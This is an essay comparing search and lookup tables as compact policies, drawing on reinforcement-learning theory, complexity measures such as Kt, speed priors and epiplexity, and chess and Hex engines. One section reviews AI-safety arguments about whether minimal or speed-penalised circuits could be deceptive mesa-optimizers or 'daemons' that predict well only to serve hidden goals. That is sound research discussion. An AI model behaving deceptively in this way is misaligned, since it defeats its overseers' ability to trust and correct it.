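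In the one environment they examined closely, the best policy had 765 pieces. Listing the points where that policy switches takes about 24,000 bits, at 32 bits per number. The two transition rules take at most 512 bits, and a planning program of 250 characters would add 2,000. Planning is also quick, because ten steps with two actions give only 1,024 sequences to check. Unless the policy follows some regularity that nobody has noticed, search is by far the shorter description. This environment therefore supports the compression argument better than the one in the theorem does.

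The training results in that environment support the argument less clearly. A standard method that learns a Q-function by trial and error did not find a near-optimal policy, even with 16,384 hidden neurons and a million training runs. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a lack of representational power, since the optimal Q-function had about 40,000 pieces. But the policy had only 765 pieces, so a Q-function with far fewer than 40,000 could still rank the two actions correctly, and training may have been part of the problem. The agent came close to the optimal reward when the researchers added a planner that looked three steps ahead with a learned model, but the network had not developed a planner in training.

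### Knowing the total and knowing the next move

Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, objected that Dong's environment was very special and that counting straight pieces does not work for functions in general. They instead used circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, in which a gate can take any number of inputs. They call a function simple if circuits with a fixed number of layers can compute it for every input size *n* with a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Computer scientists call this class AC⁰. The fixed number of layers makes these circuits somewhat like a neural network that passes its input through once.

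One of their environments is a row of *n* bits. With each action, the agent flips any two bits, and it gets the reward when every bit is 0. A small circuit can compute both the transition and the reward. The value of a state is harder to compute because it depends on whether the number of 1s is even. The agent can remove an even number of 1s in pairs, but if the number is odd, one will always remain. Circuits with a fixed number of layers need exponentially many gates to compute whether the number of 1s is even.

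But a good policy doesn't need this information. It can find the first two 1s and flip them, which a small circuit with a fixed number of layers can do. If the number of 1s is odd, no other choice would have worked either.

Zhu and colleagues proved their main theorem for a broader family of environments called majority MDPs. In these, the agent has to make a row of bits match a target pattern, while a pointer visits every position in some order. At each step the agent either flips the bit at the pointer or moves the pointer on. Once the row matches and the pointer has reached the end, every remaining step gives a reward of 1. With three bits, for example, the agent has seven steps. If two bits are wrong, it needs three steps to move the pointer to the end and two to flip the bits, so it earns a reward on each of the last two steps.

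A circuit has to count the wrong bits to compute this value. The first binary digit of that count shows whether more than half are wrong, and circuits with a fixed number of layers need exponentially many gates to determine this. The theorem covers every target pattern, every order of the pointer, and nearly all cases in which flips work only under randomly chosen conditions.

However, the theorem is about the Q-function, not the policy. In their proof, Zhu and colleagues describe an optimal policy that only checks whether the bit at the pointer matches the target. Their result is therefore a reason for an agent to learn a model or a policy instead of a Q-function, but it does not show that the agent needs to search.

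### Policies that no small network can compute

A policy can also be hard to represent. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2024) builds environments around 3-SAT, a problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of truth values satisfies every condition. A given choice is easy to check, but finding one that works may be very hard, because 100 variables have about 10³⁰ possible combinations of values. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

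In their environment, the state contains a formula. The agent first either gives up, which earns 0.5, or continues. If it continues, it sets the variables one at a time and earns 1 if the resulting assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. The transition and reward rules are in AC⁰. But computing the best first action is NP-complete, because the agent should continue exactly when the formula has a solution.

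Feng and Zhong then extended the result to neural networks. Under a widely believed assumption about circuits, no network with a fixed number of layers and a width that grows only as a power of *n* can represent the best policy. This holds for transformers and simpler networks. But such networks can represent the environment model. They can also determine whether most of their inputs are 1, so majority MDPs show no similar gap for neural networks.

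Of all the environments in these papers, this one best fits the compression argument's account of search. The environment has a short description, and a short program could carry out its best policy by trying every combination of values and continuing if one works. Those few lines of code replace a table that has an entry for every formula, and nobody knows a fast rule that would do the same job.

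Yet a small network with a fixed number of layers cannot use that program. If it contained the model and planned with it to find the best action every time in a single pass, the network would itself represent the best policy, which the theorem rules out.

Liberatore had proved a related result that does not depend on the number of layers. In his environment, the agent draws a random 3-SAT formula and declares it satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Each variable then receives a random truth value. Declaring the formula unsatisfiable always earns 2. Declaring it satisfiable earns 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the random values satisfy the formula and 1 otherwise, where *n* is the number of variables. With three variables, there are eight combinations of values. If exactly one satisfies the formula, declaring it satisfiable earns (7 × 1 + 16)/8 = 2.875 on average, which is more than 2. If none does, declaring it satisfiable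 earns 1.

The best declaration is therefore always the true one. The same environment can produce every formula of a given size, so a single policy has to give the right answer for all of them. Liberatore concluded that no storage method can make the optimal policies of all such environments both compact and quick to use, unless small circuits exist for every NP-complete problem, which most theorists doubt. Here "compact" means that the policy's size grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the environment's description, and "quick" means that the time needed to use it is limited in the same way. A table is quick but too large to be compact, and a planner with a model is compact but, as far as anyone knows, too slow to be quick.

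An earlier theorem suggests that settling for a worse policy does not always make a compact description possible. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) describes a fixed family of environments whose optimal policies have no compact form in any of the standard types of representation. The result also covers some policies that are far from optimal.

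These results all concern the worst case. A network could learn to recognize many formulas that are easy to settle, and could guess or give up on the rest. In the environment of Feng and Zhong, an agent that always gives up still earns half of the maximum reward. A trained network would therefore probably learn heuristics, and we can conclude little from the theorems about how good those heuristics could be.

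### Describing an environment and planning in it

These results distinguish whether an environment has a short model from whether a procedure can use that model to find a good action in the available time. The compression argument tends to treat these properties together. For example, the rules of chess are short, but computing perfect play from them takes too long.

Feng and Zhong state that their results concern only the first property. They treat the error that arises when an agent computes a policy from its learned model as a separate question for future work. Their finding that the model is often the easiest thing to represent therefore does not imply that an agent with a good model will act well.

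Liberatore also distinguishes the difficulty of finding a policy from the policy's size. The answer to whether a given program eventually stops fits in one bit, but no general method can find that answer for every program. Similarly, training might need an enormous amount of computation to find a policy that takes up very little space. A network that stores such a policy doesn't need to plan while it runs, because training has already done the hard work.

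Both sides of the debate can use these theorems. Proponents can point out that a short model can imply a policy with no compact and fast direct form, so search is sometimes the only short description anyone knows. Critics can reply that in exactly those cases, search takes too long for a network that can do only a fixed amount of computation. Search is a serious candidate only when no short rule gives the answer but the network can still plan within that limit. This appears to be true of Dong's randomly generated environments, which have ten steps and two actions, and of route-finding on a small grid when the robot receives a new map each time.

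### When the policy and the model are simple but the value is not

Feng and Zhong also built environments in which the best policy is as simple as the model. The state contains a circuit of *n* gates whose outputs are initially unknown. At each step, the agent picks a gate, and the environment fills in that gate's output if its inputs are known. The agent earns a reward if the final gate outputs 1.

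The best policy is to pick the lowest-numbered gate that is ready. This rule is in AC⁰ and requires no planning. But the value of the starting state depends on the output of the whole circuit, and computing that output is P-complete. Researchers believe that running steps in parallel cannot make such problems much faster to solve, so a network with few layers probably cannot compute the value.

The agent is like someone who works through a long calculation one line at a time and can easily write each line from the previous one without knowing the final answer. The environment stores the intermediate results, so a very simple policy can carry out a long computation over many steps. The agent never compares two alternatives, although an observer who saw only its success might suspect that it had planned the whole route.

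Feng and Zhong give a general reason why value functions tend to be the hardest to represent. If a circuit can compute the Q-function and there are not too many actions, a slightly larger circuit can compare the values and choose the best action, so the policy is never much harder to represent than the Q-function. There is no comparable guarantee that a model of the environment is easier to represent than the policy.

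### When the model is the longer part

Dong and colleagues point out that the transition rule can also be much more complex than the Q-function. This can happen when part of the state changes in ways that are very hard to describe, but the reward depends only on the rest. For example, if a robot crosses a room where a television is on, a complete model of the room would have to predict the next picture on the screen, but the robot's route does not depend on it.

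Proponents of the compression argument can answer that a planner only needs to model whatever affects the reward, so it can leave out the television. This works for the television, but sometimes the relevant part of the environment is complex too. The earlier rule for keeping a car in its lane takes two 16-bit numbers. A model that predicted the car's motion from its tyres, its suspension and the road surface would take far more, and all of these affect whether the car stays in its lane. Harwood and colleagues' result for random environments also supports this, because the optimal policy in those environments carries much less information than the full list of transition probabilities.

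Feng and Zhong acknowledge that their ordering fails for some MDPs, such as one with complicated transitions and no rewards, but suggest that these may be atypical in practice. This seems too quick, since steering a car is an ordinary task for which the ordering also fails. To support their view, Feng and Zhong tested four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

They trained an agent for each robot and recorded its behaviour. They then trained small networks to reproduce the transition rule, the reward rule, the agent's policy and its Q-function. The small networks had two or three layers of 16 or 32 neurons, and learned from 30,000, 100,000 or 300,000 examples. In all 12 combinations of depth, width and number of examples, each run five times, the error was largest for the Q-function and second largest for the policy. Zhu and colleagues had run a similar experiment on five robots,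 using networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. They did not test the policy, but the Q-function again had a much larger error than the transition and reward rules for every robot.

These experiments are only weak evidence that planning is the more compact solution. The functions that Feng and Zhong call optimal came from a trained agent whose networks had layers of 256 neurons, so some of the functions' complexity may be accidental. Both groups also tested single-step predictions. A robot's position changes little in one step, so a network can get much of the answer right by copying the current state. But a planner has to apply its model many times in a row, and small errors can build up.

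Dong and colleagues looked for realistic tasks in which the best Q-function was too complex for a large network, but found none. They tried a humanoid robot with varying goals, a robot hand that turns a cube and several other standard tests. With enough training, a network without a planner matched the best performance known on each. Adding their planner helped the agents learn from less experience but did not improve their final performance.

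## Complexity measures that charge for running time

A short program for the best policy is of little use to a network that cannot finish running it. Some complexity measures therefore count computation as well as length, and the weight they give to computation determines whether search still counts as the simplest solution.

Suppose a robot has to open any of 2²⁰ (about a million) locks. Each lock has a number and 40 switches, and exactly one setting of the switches opens it. A short formula determines whether a given setting opens the lock with a given number, but nobody knows a faster way to find the right setting than trying every setting.

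The robot could run a search program that tests one setting after another. Suppose the program takes 2,000 bits, including the formula. If each test counts as one step, opening a lock takes up to 2⁴⁰ steps, or about 1.1 trillion. The robot could instead store a table with the 40-bit setting for each of the 2²⁰ locks. The table takes 2²⁰ × 40 = 41,943,040 bits, and reading an entry takes perhaps 64 steps.

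### A logarithmic charge

Leonid Levin's measure Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

Kt(*x*) = the minimum of |*p*| + log₂ *t*, over all programs *p* that print *x*,

where |*p*| is the program's length in bits and *t* is the number of steps it takes. Levin developed Kt in the early 1970s but, as the complexity theorist Eric Allender notes, did not publish a formal definition until 1984.

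For a policy, *t* can be the number of steps needed to make one decision. The search program's total is then 2,000 bits for its length plus 40 for more than a trillion steps, or 2,040 bits, while the table's total is 41,943,046 bits. Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues point out in *Frontier Search* that under Kt, a program *m* bits shorter than another can run 2ᵐ times as long for the same total. No physical computer could run the search long enough for its total to exceed the table's.

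The logarithm in Kt comes from Levin search, which runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of *l* bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the available time. A program that needs *t* steps therefore finishes after roughly 2ˡ × *t* total steps, the logarithm of which is *l* + log₂ *t*. So Kt measures how long it would take to find a program by blind trial and run it once. It is less suitable for measuring the time spent running a program repeatedly.

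A speed prior applies the same idea to the weights a learner gives programs before it sees any data. Schmidhuber (2002) introduced the original version in *The Speed Prior*. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that a program contributes 2^(−2|*p*|)/*t* to this prior, up to a constant factor. Doubling the running time halves the weight and adding one bit of length divides it by four, so the speed prior penalizes length more heavily, relative to time, than Kt does. Filan et al. also propose a variant with weights of 2^(−|*p*|)/*t*, which matches Kt exactly.

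In this variant, all the outputs that take more than *t* steps to compute share a total weight of at most 1/*t*. For 2⁴⁰ steps, that is less than one in a trillion. This penalizes search heavily, but the table's weight is smaller still, at about 2 to the power of minus 42 million.

The logarithmic time term in Kt matters more when the alternative to search is another compact procedure. A rule that opened any lock in 64 steps would have a lower Kt total than search as long as it was less than 34 bits longer than the search program. The advantage of a fast rule also grows with the number of switches. With *n* switches, search takes 2ⁿ steps, which adds *n* bits to its total. A rule that takes *n* steps and is 100 bits longer would have the lower total for 107 or more switches.

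For programs that will run many times, Sun and colleagues also describe a criterion that replaces the length in Kt with a root of the length. With a square root, the search program scores about 45 + 40 = 85, and a set of heuristics that takes 3,000 bits and 64 steps scores about 55 + 6 = 61. Lower is better, so this criterion favors the heuristics, although they score almost 1,000 bits worse than the search program under Kt. The full table still scores worst, at about 6,482.

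### Linear charges and circuit size

A linear charge adds a fixed number of bits, λ, for every step, so the total is |*p*| + λ*t*. If λ is 1, the total is 1.1 trillion bits for search and about 42 million for the table, which reverses the ranking. The totals are equal when λ is about one bit for every 26,000 steps. If λ is one millionth, search has the lower total again.

Search can also regain its advantage when the table is larger. With 2⁴⁰ locks instead of 2²⁰, the table would take 44 trillion bits, while opening one lock by search would still take 1.1 trillion steps. Search would then have the lower total even at a charge of one bit per step. A linear charge therefore favours the table only when there are few situations to store compared with the number of candidates that search must test.

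Circuit size counts the gates in a circuit without loops. To search, such a circuit needs a separate copy of the testing formula for each of the 2⁴⁰ settings, which would take 1.1 trillion gates even if each copy took only one. A circuit can store the table in about 22 million gates, using one million to recognize the lock's number and 21 million to produce the 40 switch positions.

| Measure | Search | Table | Lower cost |
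|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 2,000 | 41,943,040 | Search |
| Kt | 2,040 | 41,943,046 | Search |
| Speed prior, as a number of halvings | 4,040 | 83,886,086 | Search |
| Length plus steps (λ = 1) | 1.1 trillion | 41,943,104 | Table |
| Length plus a millionth of the steps | 1.1 million | 41,943,040 | Search |
| Circuit size, in gates | At least 1.1 trillion | About 22 million | Table |

Circuit size and the linear charge agree here because they are polynomially related. *Power from Random Strings* (Allender, Buhrman and colleagues, 2005) shows this for KT, a measure that adds the running time itself instead of its logarithm. A function with a very high value under one measure therefore also has a high value under the other. In the paper's conversion, however, a program that takes *t* steps becomes a circuit whose size can grow as *t*³, so the two measures can still rank similar procedures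 differently.

A fixed budget, as in Vendrov's argument about networks, is the crudest way to penalize running time. It excludes any procedure that exceeds the limit and does not penalize the rest. With a limit of a million steps, the robot cannot use the search program, however short it is.

### Running the search in advance

The robot's designers could also run the search once for every lock and store the results. This would take up to 2⁶⁰ steps. At a billion steps per second, one computer would need about 36 years and 10,000 computers about 32 hours. The robot could then open any lock in 64 steps, instead of searching for up to 18 minutes each time. After about a million openings, the stored results would have saved as many steps as the preparation took.

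The table now holds the results of a search, but the robot that reads it does not search. Both robots follow the same policy, so its Kolmogorov complexity is the same for both.

In Maxwell's terms, the table is compressible but not compressed, because a program of little more than 2,000 bits can generate all 42 million of its bits. The comparison above counted the bits the table takes up, not the length of its shortest description. A training process that favoured systems with low Kolmogorov complexity would give the search program almost no advantage over the table. To favour search, it would have to penalize the bits that the system actually stores.

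### Can the smallest circuit search?

If training penalizes computation heavily enough, perhaps it would never produce a system that searches. AI safety researchers have examined an extreme case, in which training always finds the smallest circuit that solves a task. In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano asked whether such a circuit could be a "daemon", a system with its own goals that makes good predictions only because they serve those goals. He suspected that it could not, because if a daemon uses complicated reasoning to conclude that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and just predict.

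He had no proof, and the useful part of a daemon might be so entangled with the rest that no efficient procedure could extract it. He thought the question mattered little in itself, because almost all realistic training strongly favours simplicity, for example by making parts of a network share weights. But he hoped answering it would help with more important problems.

Christiano's intuition covers only unnecessary reasoning about goals. A circuit could drop that reasoning and still search for the answer to the problem. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues made a broader conjecture, that penalizing running time makes mesa-optimizers less likely. The extreme version of this conjecture is that a minimal circuit, one with as few gates as the task allows, cannot be a mesa-optimizer.

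Later that year, Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that tasks that require learning at run time, such as labelling images from supplied examples, are a problem for this hope. He assumes that, for some set of such tasks, the smallest circuit with a good average score searches for a suitable policy and then runs it. He then combines the tasks into one that starts with the environment picking a task at random. A circuit's expected score on the combined task equals its average score on the separate tasks, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. If its search finds a deceptive policy for any of the original tasks, the minimal circuit for the combined task is deceptive.

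Hubinger accepts that a lookup table would probably be smaller at first, but expects a learning circuit to be smaller once there are enough tasks. For instance, if the learning circuit takes ten billion gates and a stored solution takes 1,000 gates per task, the learning circuit is smaller once there are more than ten million tasks.

Rohin Shah objected that the fastest program would have the right policy built in. People use machine learning to recognize images because they cannot write a direct program, but such a program would be faster if someone could find it. Christiano's intuition would then apply to search as well, since a faster program could contain the search's result and skip the search. Shah suggested that a program for several tasks could first check which task it faces and then run the best policy for it.

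Hubinger replied that a minimal circuit is not the same thing as the fastest program. This is clearly right for the locks. Reading the table takes only 64 steps because a computer can leave most of it unread, but building it into a circuit takes 22 million gates because every entry adds to the circuit's size. Shah at first argued that the two measures were closely related, then withdrew the argument.

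Hubinger added that some families of tasks are too large for a table even if only speed counts. His example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex function, which is shaped like a bowl. In one dimension, the slope at any point shows which side the minimum is on, so a program can halve the remaining range with each check, making it about a trillion times smaller after 40 checks. If ten numbers specify each function and each number has 1,000 possible values, a table would need 10³⁰ entries. Hubinger thought the fastest method for all convex functions would be something like gradient descent, which would count as search even in Vendrov's narrow sense.

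Shah agreed that a table would not be the fastest solution for an infinite set of functions, but he expected good heuristics to do better than general optimization on tasks with a reasonable amount of structure. Some convex functions support his view. For example, the minimum of *ax*² + *bx* + *c* is at −*b*/2*a*, so a program given the coefficients does not need to search. Convex functions in general have no such formula.

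John Wentworth noticed that Hubinger's proof doesn't use the assumption that the circuit searches, or any property of deception. It shows that if the minimal circuit for a set of tasks has some property on one of them, then some single task has a minimal circuit with that property. The converse is trivial, because a set can contain just one task. The proof therefore shows that two open questions are equivalent, without answering either. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, but said that search gives a plausible reason to think its assumptions hold.

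Whether a minimal circuit searches therefore depends on the task. The examples of convex functions and learning from supplied data give good reason to expect that some minimal circuits do, so the extreme form of the 2019 conjecture is probably false. The weaker form may still be right, because penalizing gates would replace search with a table in the lock example and could replace it with heuristics in other tasks.

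### Charging for speed and length together

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) considers a training process that favours both short and fast procedures. The balance depends on how many steps of running time count the same as one bit of description, a rate the post's author hopes developers can influence. The main question is whether the process penalises storing a fact more than working it out by search each time.

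For a single lock, storing the setting takes 40 bits. Finding it by trial takes 2⁴⁰ steps, which adds 40 bits under Kt but more than a trillion at one bit per step. The post predicts that storage will take fewer bits than search at most reasonable exchange rates between steps and bits, because search has to consider several candidates before finding the right one, but it describes this as a vague intuition. The argument also leaves out an advantage of search, since the same 2,000-bit program opens every lock, while each stored setting opens only one.

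The author uses this intuition to argue that penalizing running time would discourage deception. A deceptive system has to work out in each task that it should do what its trainers want, a step that a system with roughly the intended goal can skip. However, all the systems the author compares contain the same search routine, so the argument, even if correct, gives no reason to expect a system without search. One commenter objected that the author builds the mesa-optimizers from a ready-made optimizing routine without explaining how training would produce one.

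Penalizing a network for running time during training is also hard, because networks usually run for a fixed number of layers or rounds, and gradient descent does not change that number. The author suggests starting with a few rounds of computation per action and adding more only if the network performs badly. A commenter proposed letting the network learn a probability of stopping after each round, then averaging the rounds' outputs, weighted by these probabilities. The author replied that later rounds could produce larger outputs to make up for their lower weights.

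Too much pressure for speed could harm learning. The post quotes an objection from Hubinger, who uses network size as a rough measure of running time. The smallest network that can fit its training data tends to generalize especially badly, and much larger networks do better. A commenter added that pressure for speed alone would just produce a lookup table of the training data. The author agreed that this would happen under extreme pressure, but thought that a moderate penalty on running time would do little harm and would leave time for more training.

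A theorem by Filan and colleagues gives some support to combining pressure for short descriptions with pressure for short running times. If some program can generate a fixed sequence in polynomial time, a predictor based on their variant of the speed prior makes a number of errors that grows no faster than the logarithm of the sequence's length. So penalizing running time need not prevent a learner from generalizing. But this variant penalizes only the logarithm of running time, and the result does not cover the heavier penalties that would discourage search.

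### Description length for observers with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a measure with a fixed time limit. They consider every program *P* that can assign probabilities to data *X* within *T* steps, and choose the one that minimizes

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)].

Epiplexity applies the minimum description length principle with a limit on running time. Among the programs that run within the limit, it selects the one that minimizes the program's length plus the length of the data encoded with it. The length of that program is the epiplexity of the data, which measures how much structure an observer with that much time can learn. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) connects time-bounded description lengths to the speed prior. However, a speed prior gives slower programs gradually less weight, while epiplexity excludes programs that exceed the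 limit and does not penalize the others for their running time.

Suppose the data record ten openings of every lock, and the task is to predict the settings from the lock numbers. An observer that can take 2⁴⁰ steps per prediction needs only the 2,000-bit search program. If the observer is limited to a million steps per prediction, the best program would be close to the full table, because storing each setting once takes a tenth of the space of writing it out ten times. Reducing the observer's time therefore raises epiplexity from about 2,000 bits to 42 million.

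Finzi and colleagues point out that Kolmogorov complexity treats a function and its inverse as equally complex, up to a constant, because a short program can invert a function by trying every possible input. The lock-opening program does this. A time limit removes the guarantee, so an observer may need a much longer program to compute the inverse than to compute the function. Finzi and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that there is no fixed limit on how much longer the best predictor can be than the program that generated the data.

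They also tested how the preferred solution changes with the available computation. Their data came from a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, updated at each step by a simple rule. Transformers had to predict the row after 64 steps. Some predicted it directly, while others wrote out the row after every four steps, which let them use the same weights 16 times.

With little computation, the direct models gave the shorter total description. As computation increased, their descriptions grew longer, apparently because they learned more of the moving patterns in the rows and what happens when these collide. Past a certain amount of computation, the 16-stage models suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these models had probably learned the simple rule and applied it repeatedly. Models with two, four or eight stages had no advantage over direct prediction.

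This is good evidence that a short, slow procedure can replace a long, fast one when enough computation is available. But the short procedure is not a search, because it follows a single course of events and compares no candidates. The researchers also trained the staged models on the intermediate rows, so gradient descent did not have to discover the loop. They regard the sudden drop as unusual and expect that, with natural data, more computation will usually lead to longer descriptions.

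Another of their experiments comes closer to search. They applied a different rule to a row of 32 cells for four steps, hid up to five cells of the starting row and trained a transformer to predict the result. The computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. This would fit a network that tries every possible combination of values for the hidden cells (32 combinations when five are hidden) and drops those that conflict with the part of the result it has already seen. The researchers inferred this from the amount of computation used in training and did not identify the procedure inside the network. Epiplexity also rose as they hid more cells. Accurate prediction required a more complex procedure, so the experiment does not show that pressure for short descriptions produced it.

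Epiplexity does not show how a trained network does its task either. Finzi and colleagues estimate the network's description length by encoding the training process that produced it, because repeating that process would rebuild the network. A rough version of the estimate adds up how far the error at each stage of training exceeds the final error. The result can be much smaller than the size of the weights, just as a short program can generate the whole table of lock settings. The time limit covers training as well as use, so a network could do most of its computation in training and very little when it runs.

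Ordinary training does not minimize epiplexity either. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that existing ways of estimating it do not naturally give gradient descent a low-compute signal to follow on each batch of examples. Engineers can use epiplexity to compare datasets, but whether gradient descent itself favours short procedures depends on how training changes the weights.

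## Stored knowledge against search in game-playing programs

Chess programmers have to choose between storing answers and working them out, and they have measured the results. Some chess programs store the outcome of every position in one part of the game. Others fit into four kilobytes and search for a few seconds before each move. Large neural networks can choose strong moves without added search.

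Programmers compare playing strength using Elo ratings. The gap between two players' ratings predicts the score between them, so a player rated 400 points higher should win about 91% of the available game points. A rating only has meaning within the group of players that produced it, so ratings from different lists are not directly comparable.

### From 18 terabytes to four kilobytes

An endgame tablebase records the outcome of every position with a small number of pieces. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof reports that there are 423,836,835,667,331 legal positions with seven pieces and that the tables take up 18.4 terabytes. That is about 0.35 bits per position. Recording which of three equally likely outcomes applies would take 1.58 bits, and the tables also record how far a winning player is from the next capture or pawn move, so the entries must be very regular. The tables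 took five months to compute on two machines, one of which could run 384 threads at once. Like the table of lock settings, they hold the results of a search run in advance, in this case working backwards from checkmate.

Eight pieces can form about 90 times as many positions as seven. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial eight-piece table that takes up 63 tebibytes. It holds only 1.3% of the legal eight-piece positions, but these include about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach in real games. A partial table can therefore be far more useful than its share of legal positions suggests if its makers choose the entries well. But Lichess does not expect a full eight-piece table in the foreseeable future, and a chess game starts with 32 pieces.

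At the other extreme, programmers compete to write the strongest engine that fits into 4,096 bytes. Chessdom's *Tiniest of engines produce a 3000 ELO+ show at TCEC 4k* reports on one such contest, whose two best entrants had ratings above 3000. One of them was 4ku, whose smallest version is 3,937 bytes (kz04px, *4ku*). This version is compressed source code, so it needs a compiler on the computer that runs it, and a strict count would include some of that compiler. Counting it may add little to the size, because GediminasMasaitis's *4k.c* describes an engine that fits within the same limit and runs without a compiler or outside libraries.

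These engines have become much stronger without growing. Masaitis's *4ku 3.0* gave version 2.0 a rating of 2692, and version 5.1 has a rating of 3059 on the May 2026 blitz list from CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs. The engines still have odd gaps in their knowledge. Someone who replied to Masaitis complained that the engine sometimes failed to win with a king and queen against a lone king, an ending that the tablebase always plays correctly.

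Neural networks can play chess without most of the search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used the engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the value of every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. The resulting 15.3 billion values would have taken a single computer 8,864 days to produce. They then trained transformers with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters to predict the values. To play, the largest network rates each legal move and the program picks the one with the highest rating. This is still search in the narrow sense, but it covers only the next move.

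The network did not simply memorize the values. It solved 95.4% of the puzzles in the main test, although only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training. It is also too small to store every value separately. At seven bits each, the values would take up about 107 billion bits, while the network's 270 million 16-bit parameters total 4.3 billion.

The 270-million-parameter network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. *Beyond Search-Imitation*, a 2026 paper on chess without search, cites this gap as a reason not to rely on any single figure. It also describes a network whose puzzle accuracy rose while its playing strength did not. Some of the moves behind the 270-million-parameter network's ratings came from a search. In clearly won positions the network tended to play aimlessly instead of finishing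 the game, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the best moves once both programs agreed that the game was won.

Full engines combine search with a large store of learned knowledge. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 examines more than 500 million positions per second and evaluates them with a trained network. Stockfish 19 is up to 44 points stronger, although its developers made the program file smaller by removing redundant features. Stockfish can also use a tablebase when few pieces remain.

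| Player | Size | Computation per move | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-piece tablebase | 18.4 terabytes | A few lookups for each legal move | Perfect with seven pieces or fewer; cannot play other positions |
| 4ku 5.1 | At most 4,096 bytes | About 3 seconds on one processor | 3059 (CCRL blitz) |
| Transformer without deep search | 270 million parameters | About 427 billion arithmetic operations | 2299 against programs, 2895 against people (Lichess blitz) |
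| Stockfish 17.1 | No figure in its developers' release notes | About 3 seconds on eight processors | 3792 (CCRL blitz) |

The times are based on a 60-move game at CCRL's limit of two minutes plus one second per move. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure for the transformer's computation, assuming 20 legal moves per position.

On the CCRL list, 4ku is 733 points behind Stockfish and would score between one and two points in 100 games against it. Stockfish's additional processors, better search and trained network all contribute to the gap, so it does not measure the effect of the extra bytes alone. The tablebase is about 4.5 billion times as large as 4ku but cannot play the opening move.

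The table also shows that stored knowledge does not always save computation. In three seconds, one processor of the kind CCRL uses goes through roughly ten billion clock cycles and can complete a few instructions in each. That is probably less total work than the 427 billion operations the transformer needs. The main difference is that the transformer does most of its operations in parallel and passes each move through only 16 layers, whereas the engine takes billions of steps one after another. In Vendrov's terms, a network of this kind has plenty of operations but few serial steps.

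Ruoss and colleagues tested how much serial steps matter by changing the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Puzzle accuracy rose from 54.7% with two layers to 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with 16. Using 32 layers brought no further gain, so something other than the number of serial steps had become the limit.

### Adding search to a fixed network

The clearest way to measure the value of search is to keep the stored knowledge the same and change only the computation. Braun (2026) did this in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* with a network of 6.32 million parameters, trained by self-play for two and a half days. The search repeatedly follows a promising line of play to a new position, evaluates that position with the network, and uses the evaluation to choose where to look next.

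| Searches per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

Search added almost 1,600 rating points without changing the network's weights. The gains shrank steadily as the number of searches grew. Going from 100 to 1,000 searches added 469 points, while the last tenfold increase added 137. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, going from 9 million to 270 million parameters added 274 points and multiplied the computation per move by 30. The two rating scales differ, but adding a short search routine to a small network clearly improved play a lot for very little extra code.

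How a search divides its time also affects how well it plays. In the same tournament, one version of Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move, or about 1.5 seconds per position. Another version had the same total time but could divide it unevenly among the moves, and its rating was 224 points higher. This supports Wentworth's reply to Vendrov that good search does not spend equal effort on every candidate.

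Better networks can replace some of this search. Monroe and colleagues designed a transformer around the geometry of the chessboard and trained it on games from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned from self-play. Their model has 191 million parameters and reached a rating of 2374 with a single pass through the network. The 270-million-parameter transformer had a rating of 2299 and needed 56 times as much computation. A design that suits the game can therefore reduce both storage and computation, so it is hard to say how much of either a given playing strength requires.

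When their network evaluated every legal move instead of choosing one directly, its rating rose to 2466. AlphaZero, with a network of 27.6 million parameters and 400 search steps per move, had scored 2470 in the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran. The two ratings are comparable because the 270-million-parameter transformer has the same rating on both scales. With about seven times as many parameters as AlphaZero, the newer network therefore roughly matched a 400-step search by comparing about 20 moves, although it also had a better design and different training. Search was still worth adding. In the full Leela engine, which uses search, the new network played more than 100 points better than an older one of similar size, and Leela went on to beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

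### Training more to search less

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far extra training can replace search at play time. The game was Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks by self-play on boards of different sizes. On the 9 by 9 board, Jones tested copies saved at different stages of training, with searches of 1 to 512 positions per move.

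With each tenfold increase in training computation, a player could search about one-fifteenth as many positions per move and play equally well, down to a minimum of one position. A player that needed 225 positions per move could therefore search only one after 100 times as much training. Jones was surprised that training could replace search so easily, because a search has to improve only one move while training has to improve play in every position.

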